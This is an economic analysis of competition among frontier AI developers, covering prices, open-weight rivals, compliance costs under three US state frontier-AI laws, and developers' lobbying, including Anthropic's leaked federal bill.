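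The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. This is good for buyers but is weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because prices can fall with costs while margins stay the same. In the example market, two firms charge 2c, where c is the unit cost, so an 80% fall in c cuts the price by 80% and leaves their percentage margin unchanged. The OECD adds that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a finished task may cost more even as the price per token falls.

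### Pressure from open-weight models

Revenue figures understate the importance of open-weight models. Menlo Ventures estimates that these models account for 19% of the tokens companies use but only 4% of what companies spend. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that Menlo puts average prices at $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI charge the average price for closed models, their 86% of API spending corresponds to about 73% of the tokens. If they charge more than the average, their share of tokens is smaller.

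Most of what American companies spend on open models goes to Chinese ones. Moonshot's Kimi gets 61% of this spending and DeepSeek gets 15%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American model, gets 7%. The index for open models alone is about 4,100, as high as for the whole API market, but Moonshot has little power to raise the price of a model once it has released it, because other companies can run the model and sell access.

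Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A buyer who could use an open model will pay for a closed one only if the improvement is worth the extra cost. Suppose a task takes 10 million tokens, which at the average prices cost $7.00 with a closed model and $1.30 with an open one. Suppose also that each failure takes $50 worth of an employee's time to fix. If the closed model fails 10% of the time and the open one 25%, the average cost per task is $12.00 with the closed model and $13.80 with the open one. The closed model is cheaper overall, even though its tokens cost five times as much. If the open model's failure rate drops to 18%, its cost per task falls to $10.30, and the closed developer has to cut its price or lose the customer.

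The pressure is therefore strongest for simple work and weakest where mistakes are expensive. Coding with agents is the main example of work for which companies pay for the best models, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Kharazian can assign to a department. Customer service may be different. Its share rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks cheaper, faster models could do much of this work. Companies have so far shown little sign of a general move away from expensive models, whose share of spending on Ramp rose slightly in October.

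This competition also depends on developers continuing to release their models. In October 2026 Meta published the parameters of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from it. Meta could therefore stop releasing such models if its strategy changed, and governments could restrict Chinese ones. But neither Meta nor a government could easily withdraw the copies that companies have already downloaded.

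### Whether the threat of entry is enough

A market with one seller can still have low prices if other firms could enter quickly. The economist William Baumol and his colleagues developed this idea in the early 1980s and called such a market contestable. In a perfectly contestable market, if the incumbent charges more than its average cost, a new firm can enter, undercut it, take its customers and leave again if prices fall. The incumbent therefore keeps its price down to deter entry.

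Buyers can pay much less when a single seller faces the threat of entry than when two sellers are safe from it. Suppose the fixed cost F in the example market is $20 billion. Two firms that are safe from entry charge 2c. A single firm in a perfectly contestable market can earn only enough to cover its costs, so $20 billion of its $100 billion in revenue covers F and the other $80 billion covers the cost of serving customers. Its price is therefore 1.25c.

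The theory of contestable markets requires that an entrant has access to the same technology, can get its investment back if it leaves, and can win customers before the incumbent cuts its prices. Planes can easily move to another route, so airlines once seemed to fit. Economists later found that fares depended on how many airlines actually flew a route. In a perfectly contestable market, that number would not affect fares.

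Frontier AI fits the theory of contestable markets worse than airlines do, because training costs are sunk and incumbents can change their prices much faster than an entrant can train a model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anyone considering funding a new developer has to expect similar cuts in response, which could remove the profit that made entry attractive.

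On the other hand, many customers could switch with little trouble. Only 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp pay for any AI, but the shares that pay Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% pay both. That is half of the businesses that pay for AI. Google's new Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job, according to Patience. Switching may become harder as companies build more of their work on one developer's agent platform. Of the 75 companies in Marshall's survey that had OpenAI's agent tools, 52 had made them their main platform.

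Hosting open-weight models comes much closer to Baumol's ideal. A hosting company can download a model, rent chips to run it and stop renting if it can't make a profit. Contestability therefore reasonably describes the market for work that open models do well. At the frontier, the few existing rivals are the main restraint on a developer's prices.

Large technology companies are the most credible new rivals, because they already own data centres and can use money from their other businesses to cover losses. SpaceXAI's share of businesses on Ramp rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month, and Kharazian expects the company to make the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI a three-way race. One month of growth from a low base is weak evidence for that, but it shows that companies will try another supplier.

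### How durable the concentration looks

The leaders' positions have changed quickly. Google lost more than half of its share of API spending in a year, and ChatGPT lost 20 percentage points of American prompts in five months. But most of what one leader lost went to another. Anthropic and OpenAI together gained 19 points of API spending while Google lost 12, so smaller developers lost share too.

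Large market shares have not yet brought large profits. 孙 reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Patience reports that Anthropic's operating margin was 11% by the company's own adjusted measure. Pejic thinks OpenAI will struggle to raise as much money as Anthropic and Google and may fall behind. If he is right, the market for business customers could become even more concentrated, and today's prices may depend partly on investors' willingness to cover losses.

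The revenue also depends on few customers. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp. Patience cites a report that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Customers of that size can negotiate discounts, and they save the most by moving routine work to open models. If a few of them did so, the two companies' market shares could change within months. Becoming a third or fourth large seller of frontier models would be much harder for a new company without the resources of a Meta or a SpaceX.

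## How regulation can raise the cost of entry

When two or three companies make most of the sales, one company entering or leaving the market changes the price for every buyer. Regulation can affect the number of sellers through the fixed cost of complying, delay before a model goes on sale, liability for harm, and officials' discretion over what a developer must do.

Compliance costs are mostly fixed. Lawyers, auditors and safety staff do roughly the same work whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so their pay adds to F, the yearly fixed cost in the example market.

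A developer loses sales while officials examine its new model. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model during the review, but an entrant with only one model has nothing to sell and must still pay its researchers and computing bills.

Liability means having to pay for the damage a product causes. This cost grows with use, so it mostly adds to c, the cost of serving each unit. A columnist in The Alpena News contrasts liability, which "scales with what a product does", with the fixed cost of an audit. In the example market, an equal rise in c for every firm makes AI more expensive but drives no firm out. In practice, though, defending a lawsuit is partly a fixed cost, and one large judgment can bankrupt a startup. Vague liability may also hurt firms with new methods most. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) argues that courts and regulators treat unfamiliar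 risks more harshly than familiar ones, so developers will stay with established methods even when a new one might be safer. The paper offers no data for this.

Compliance costs are hard to predict when regulators can add requirements later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, creates an office that can add reporting and publication requirements. Potential investors in a new developer have to allow for rules that do not exist yet. Incumbents face the same uncertainty, but they already have revenue to cover the cost of complying.

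### How a firm can gain from higher costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by enough. The standard account of this strategy is *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). The paper compares it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, because a competitor with higher costs sells less and the price goes up. It works even if the competitor stays in the market, and the firm that benefits doesn't need more money than its competitors. The paper lists regulation and product standards among the possible methods, along with advertising races and exclusive contracts.

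The economist Oliver Williamson analysed a lawsuit about American coal mining, where an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for every firm. The agreement hurt smaller firms more because they relied more on labour than the dominant firms, which relied more on machines.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the price as given. A rule that raises the rivals' marginal costs makes them produce less, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It is sure to gain if the price it can charge for that output rises by more than its own average cost. The rise in price is

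m / (1 + e/((1 − s)f))

where m is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost and s is the dominant firm's share of sales. The other two terms are elasticities: e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and f is the percentage by which rivals expand production when it does.

Suppose a rule adds $1.00 to the rivals' cost per unit. If the dominant firm has 60% of sales, e is 1 and f is 2.5, the price rises by $0.50, so the firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $0.50. If it has 90% of sales, the price rises by only $0.20, because the rivals are too small to affect it much. A firm therefore has more to gain from a rule that burdens a substantial competitor than from one that burdens a few tiny ones.

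Unequal costs have a similar effect in the example market, even though it has no dominant firm. With three firms, the price is half the sum of their unit costs. If a rule raises the third firm's unit cost by 20% and the other two firms' by 5%, the price rises from 1.5c to 1.65c. Before fixed costs, the two less affected firms' earnings rise from $11.1 billion to $13.2 billion each, and the third firm's fall to $7.4 billion.

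### A yearly compliance cost in the example market

Fixed compliance costs, by contrast, affect competition only if they make a firm leave the market or stay out, because they don't change how much a firm wants to sell. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that when this happens, the remaining firms can gain even if the rule raises their own fixed costs as much as their rival's, or somewhat more.

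Suppose every firm in the example market must pay a yearly compliance cost, R. Three firms can survive only if each one's earnings of $11.1 billion cover F + R, so the third firm leaves when R exceeds the profit it was making.

| Fixed cost F | Profit per firm with three firms | R needed to remove the third firm | Profit per firm with two firms, after paying that R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | $0.11 billion | just over $0.11 billion | $13.9 billion |
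| $8 billion | $3.1 billion | just over $3.1 billion | $13.9 billion |

After the third firm leaves, the price rises from 1.5c to 2c. Buyers still spend $100 billion but get 25% less AI for it. Their loss, usually measured as the area beside the demand curve between the two prices, is $100 billion × ln(2/1.5), or about $28.8 billion a year. If F is $11 billion, the firms' combined profit rises by about $27.4 billion, so nearly all of what buyers lose goes to the two remaining firms.

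The surviving firms benefit from a wide range of compliance costs. Going from three firms to two raises each survivor's earnings before fixed costs by $13.9 billion, so any compliance cost R below that amount that removes the third firm leaves the other two better off. The survivors don't have to be more efficient than the firm that leaves, or know in advance which firm that will be. If three identical firms have equal chances of survival, a compliance cost just high enough to remove one gives each an expected profit of about $9.3 billion, well above what it earned before.

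A cost below the threshold has the opposite effect. If F is $8 billion and R is $100 million, no firm leaves and the price stays at 1.5c, because R does not appear in the pricing formula. Each firm loses $100 million a year, so it has a reason to oppose the rule. If F is $11 billion, an R of $100 million is still slightly too low to make a firm leave, but $120 million is enough.

Ordinary paperwork therefore affects competition at the frontier only if some firm is close to breaking even. The same applies to a firm that has not yet entered, since it will compare its expected earnings with F + R before it starts training. The threshold would be less sharp in reality than in the model, because firms differ and investors can cover losses for years.

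### Whether delay or refusal weighs more

Under approval regulation, a company cannot legally sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for frontier AI and uses the history of American drug law to explain its benefits. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for taste, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required evidence of safety before sale and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to object. Congress extended the review period to 180 days in 1962.

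Delays of that length would be very expensive in AI, where models tend to offer the best value for only a few months. Each of three firms in the example market earns about $930 million a month before fixed costs. An entrant that has one model to sell each year and earns nothing while it waits would lose $5.5 billion from a 180-day delay. A delay of about 3.4 months would make its entry unprofitable if F is $8 billion, and less than four days would be enough if F is $11 billion.

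The same calculation applies to the risk of refusal. If the entrant spends F before it learns the decision, a 28% chance of refusal reduces its expected profit to zero when F is $8 billion, and a 1% chance does so when F is $11 billion. A one-month delay costs about as much as an 8% chance of refusal.

For a single developer, refusal is worse than any likely delay. Across the industry, delay may well matter more, because it affects every model that officials review, including those they approve. A regulator that almost never refuses a model can still keep entrants out by being slow. A company that can sell an older model while it waits loses less than these calculations indicate, so a delay of the same length hurts entrants more.

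The *Certified Safe* proposal would require a developer to get permission before training as well as before release. A refusal before training would still keep the developer out of the market, but the developer would lose much less money than if it were refused after training. An entrant might find it easier to raise funds if the requirements were clear at the start than if it had to spend billions before applying for permission.

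### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically on frontier AI, and none of them requires official approval of a model before release. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. All three define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and they place most duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

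| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | more than 10²⁶ operations | same | same |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | more than $500 million | same | same |
| Published safety framework | yes | yes | yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | no | no | yearly, from 2028 |
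| Filing to register the company | no | every two years | yearly |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few duties. It must publish a short report with each new model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this report covers details such as the release date, intended uses and languages. The developer must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) has similar requirements.

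The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and regularly send officials summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It also can't operate in the state without a current registration and a payment towards the cost of administering the law. The registration requirement resembles a licence, but the office has to accept a completed form, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

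Illinois adds the most expensive new duty. Every year a large developer must hire an auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A company that grows past $500 million after the start of 2028 has 90 days to comply. If few auditors qualify, an entrant may have to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for their time.

Estimates of how many companies these laws cover conflict. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number under SB 53 at five to eight, but also says no existing model reaches the computing threshold. The second claim seems to be wrong, since Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models exceed the threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

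### Estimates of the cost of compliance

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what these three laws will cost a developer. The nearest comparison is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report every three months. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this to get 333 hours per company. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, that is about $33,500 a year.

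Industry groups told the department that this figure was far too low. The highest estimate Rinehart found, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm, was between $570,000 and $815,500 per company per year. He also asked three AI models to estimate the first year's work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. None of these figures deserves much trust. Rinehart notes that when Congress's auditors reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018, they found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

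Even the highest of these estimates is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. In the example market with F at $11 billion, where the third firm is barely profitable, R has to exceed $110 million to drive it out of the market, which is more than 130 times $815,500. Even a yearly audit costing $50 million would not be enough.

These figures don't include the cost of changing what a developer does. If a large developer's framework promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards work, keeping that promise could cost it a month of sales, which is far more than the paperwork costs. But the laws currently let each company write its own framework and decide how demanding its promises are. A later law that set common safety standards would be much more expensive to comply with, and probably more useful.

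### The effect of the $500 million threshold

Legislators chose the threshold partly to protect entrants. SB 53 says it aims to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, had noted that, given concerns about barriers to competition, thresholds based on the cost of computing could limit rules to capital-intensive models. New York first defined large developers by their computing and then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The same amendment also helped incumbents by cutting the maximum penalties by 90%.

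The revenue threshold will matter more as computing gets cheaper. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier draft of the California law, cites expert estimates that a qualifying training run would cost high tens of millions of dollars. Most early-stage startups could not afford that. As the cost falls, more small companies will train models above the computing threshold, but most of their duties will still depend on their revenue.

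The exemption does little for the entrants most likely to challenge the leaders. The laws count the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so a new AI laboratory owned by Meta or Amazon counts as large from its first day. An independent startup is exempt until its revenue passes $500 million, which is 1.5% of the $33.3 billion that each of the three firms in the example market sells a year. It would lose the exemption long before it became a serious third competitor, though by then it could easily afford the paperwork.

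A company just below the $500 million revenue threshold has a small incentive to stay there. Suppose that crossing it adds $5 million a year in compliance costs, and that the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales. It would need $12.5 million of revenue above the threshold to cover those costs, so a company expecting $505 million would make slightly more money by stopping at $500 million. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue rose 13-fold in a year, would get through that range in less than four days. It would also have some time to prepare, because the laws base the threshold on the previous calendar year's revenue.

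If crossing the threshold cost $100 million, the company would need another $250 million in revenue to break even, an increase of 50%. That would make selling itself to an incumbent that already complied more tempting. So a threshold that works well for reporting duties might discourage growth if legislators attached expensive testing or a long review to it.

Exempting entrants reduces safety, because a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. The California legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Entrants therefore cannot count on the exemption lasting.

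### Evidence on entry from other industries

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applied to large and small technology firms alike. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with gains for Google and Facebook. The overall effects faded by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

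A website that shared data with a careless supplier could get into legal trouble itself, so a well-known supplier may have seemed safer. Companies choosing an AI model may think the same way, which could favour incumbents even under a law that exempts entrants. But the websites were mostly dropping suppliers they already had, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether anyone would start a new frontier developer.

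The GDPR had a larger effect on mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave, after which the number of new apps fell by half. Their model implies that users eventually lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Because the law reached the whole European market at once, other causes are hard to rule out.

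One person can write an app, unlike a frontier model, and many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small compliance cost can make them not worth keeping. In terms of the example market, a huge number of firms were right at the threshold. The finding is more relevant to small companies that build products on AI models than to frontier developers, and the three state laws do not cover those small companies.

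When entry falls after regulation becomes stricter, the fall may have other causes. The number of new American banks dropped from about 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to about one a year after it, while regulation became stricter. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) modelled decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013 and estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made new banks unprofitable. Opening a small bank costs far less than training a frontier model, but the same problem of separating causes applies to AI. If no new frontier developers appear after 2027, the price of computing may explain more of it than the state laws do.

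The best evidence on delay comes from medicine. Frazier argues that clinical trials and slow FDA reviews protect large drug companies, but he gives no figures. Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), studied high-risk medical devices and found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34% (about 7.2 months) longer than later ones. She estimated that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first. The delay had little to do with the technology's novelty, and approval became meaningfully faster once the FDA published objective guidelines.

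This partly contradicts the idea that review protects incumbents. The first frontier model of a new kind usually comes from a leading company, which might wait longest while officials worked out what to test, and followers would benefit from the resulting guidelines. But Stern's finding about small firms supports the idea, since a leader can probably survive seven months without a new model and a startup that depends on one probably can't. The finding about guidelines suggests that much of the delay comes from officials' uncertainty about their own requirements, which they can reduce without lowering the standard.

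The clearest case of regulation blocking entry is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. A Senate inquiry under Edward Kennedy found in 1975 that the board had received 79 applications from would-be airlines since 1950 and granted none. The board did not control airlines that flew only within one state, so their fares allowed a rough comparison. The inquiry found that a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost $18.75, while one between Boston and Washington, a slightly longer route that the board regulated, cost $41.67.

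The board's power was much greater than anything in the three state laws. An applicant had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could dispute this. The board also controlled fares. An AI law would be comparable if it let officials reject a developer because the market already had enough of them. Requiring a safety framework and incident reports does not give officials that power, though a licensing system with vague criteria could come closer to it over time.

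### How rules can help entrants

Regulation can also make entry easier by giving buyers a reason to trust an unfamiliar company. A hospital cannot easily tell whether a new developer's model is safe, so it may choose a well-known developer instead. A credible audit would let the new developer show that its model is safe. Frazier, who is otherwise sceptical of regulation, thinks that disclosure under laws like SB 53 can help buyers favour safer models. He suggests that some companies may have been slower to adopt xAI's Grok than ChatGPT because they worried about risk, even though the two had comparable capabilities.

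The value of this trust could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. If it led buyers in the example market to spend 10% more, each of three firms would earn an extra $1.1 billion before fixed costs, enough to cover any R up to that amount. No study has measured such an effect for frontier AI. The Illinois law requires audits only of large developers, which saves startups money but leaves them without the certificate that might help them most, unless they pay for an audit voluntarily.

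Another reply is that barriers at the frontier matter less than they seem to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, argues that most of the economic gains from AI will come from using it, so governments should focus more on adoption than on making advanced development easier. This is reasonable as long as developers compete on price. But a rule that removes the third firm in the example market also reduces adoption, because the price rises by a third and buyers get a quarter less AI.

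A national law could reduce the burden on everyone by replacing many state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules differ in which companies and models they cover and in how quickly developers must report incidents. So far the duplication among American states is modest, because the three states require nearly the same framework and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Even if fifty states each imposed a separate annual cost of $815,500, the total would be about $41 million. That is too little to drive a firm out of the example market, but it is nearly 7% of revenue for a company with $600 million in sales.

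New York and Illinois have already prepared for a national law. New York's office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of most of its own law, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. However, a national law has a disadvantage for entrants, because a national regulator that delays or refuses a model shuts it out of the whole country, while a developer that cannot satisfy one state can still sell in the other 49.

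## Whether frontier developers seek rules that protect them

In the example market, a rule that drives out the third firm can be worth up to $13.9 billion a year to each of the two that remain. That gives developers a strong reason to seek such a rule, but it does not show that any has. The companies have lobbied on AI law since 2023, and their record includes evidence both for and against the claim that they seek rules that protect them.

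### Why an industry might get the rules it wants

The capture view comes from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something industries buy from politicians with votes and money. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over entry, control over substitutes and fixed prices. He thought established firms would usually prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. His example of a substitute was margarine, which butter producers wanted to suppress, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the open-weight model.

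Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and states where the average rail journey was short had stricter limits. States where farmers owned many trucks had looser ones. Concern for safety and road wear could explain why states with better roads also had looser limits, but it doesn't explain the pattern for railways and farmers.

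The theory depends on small, organised groups outbidding a scattered public. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on the economist Mancur Olson and expects this imbalance to let companies such as Google shape the rules meant to restrain them. In the example market, losing the third firm costs buyers $28.8 billion a year. Spread evenly over 100 million customers, that is $288 each, too little to justify any one of them hiring a lobbyist.

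But some AI customers spend far more than others. A customer that spends $3 billion a year on AI would lose about $860 million a year if the third firm left, which is more than enough to pay for lobbyists. Chip makers and cloud companies also want many developers to sell to. Stigler's description of a dispersed public fits people who use chatbots at home better than it fits the companies that provide most of the leading developers' business revenue.

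Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that an industry often needs an ally with better motives. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds and gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it, which the bootleggers could not have done.

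Allies who profit from a rule can also change what it requires. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power stations had to install equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from western states. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers. Letting power stations burn western coal instead of installing the equipment would often have reduced pollution at lower cost.

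In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's comparison to AI and cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. The comparison fits AI less well than he suggested, because the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. An executive may believe that AI could kill people and also own shares in a company that would profit from rules meant to prevent that.

### Capturing a regulator and writing the rules

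A column in The Alpena News defines regulatory capture narrowly: a company that cannot get a law repealed takes control of the officials who enforce it, as the airlines did with the Civil Aeronautics Board. By this definition, nobody has yet captured an American frontier AI regulator, because the offices that enforce the state laws have barely begun work.

Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulations because it already has "custody, as the father of the regulations".

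The distinction affects both the remedy and the evidence needed. If the law is sound but officials favour the industry, legislators can make the agency more independent or restrict officials from taking jobs with the companies they oversaw. Those measures do little if the law itself favours incumbents, because even honest officials will then enforce a rule that keeps competitors out. Showing that an industry has captured an agency requires examining years of its decisions, while a company's influence on a law may be visible in drafts and amendments.

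Anthropic is the clearest example of a company helping to write the rules. In early December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his part in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote much of the letter proposing amendments and phoned the governor. Amodei said he did this because every large AI company hated the bill and a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them was neutral.

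This fits Carney's description of who writes the rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules protect incumbents. Legislators routinely ask companies for drafting help because few legislators know how a developer tests a model. The changes Anthropic asked for matter more.

### What each company has asked for

The strongest evidence that frontier developers seek rules that protect them is from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. OpenAI was then clearly ahead, and anyone trying to catch up would have needed a licence. Altman also told senators that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.

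OpenAI has mostly asked for lighter rules since then. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that the company had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". That summer OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the company welcomed the law but called for a national one.

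In July 2024 Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes made compliance cheaper for every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic's competitors, so they are better evidence that Anthropic wanted a less burdensome law than that it wanted to burden others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

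Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. Amodei says the company then pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits. It was more cautious about the RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, complained that an early version could impose multimillion-dollar fines for technical mistakes, which he called a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law after the governor signed a revised version.

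Microsoft supported licensing in May 2023. A month later, Google advised the federal government to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a central AI regulator. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it while his company, xAI, was building models large enough for the bill to cover.

Developers have also put campaign money into both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 a group of political committees called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Its backers included Andreessen's firm, a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta started its own political committees with similar aims. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

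Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic who also helped fund Leading the Future, accused Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 of pushing for an "oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that he was objecting to efforts by people close to the two companies to fund groups that campaign for stricter rules. If Lonsdale is right that such rules would entrench Anthropic, he is arguing against his own interest as a shareholder. He may be acting on principle, or he may have more to gain from his other investments.

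### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The leak shows what the company asked for in private. Safety advocates complained mainly that the bill was too weak, whereas many of Anthropic's critics had expected one that would be hard for competitors to comply with.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same thresholds. SB 53 uses a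 similar definition of catastrophic risk to decide what companies must assess and report, while the draft used its thresholds to limit when the government could act.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators, while the draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

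Blocking a model would also have been difficult. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without giving weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

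Hashim also objects that the draft would have limited who could make stronger rules later. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act would, but it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed a new act of Congress. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

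Applied to the example market, the draft would have done little to keep competitors out. Audits would be easy, so the compliance cost, R, would be low, and the government would rarely pass the court test, so there would be little delay. The low cost and short delay would help a third firm that is close to breaking even. Overriding state laws would mostly help large developers, since small ones are already exempt from most of the duties. The draft therefore looks like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government, and Hashim reads it that way. He describes it as the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch", referring to the government's conflicts with Anthropic.

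Anthropic replied that critics had mistaken the document for something more final than it was. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published policy framework written as a bill, and that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the section on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite part of it. Amodei later said that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He said he would have read every word of a real bill twice and spent weeks in Washington.

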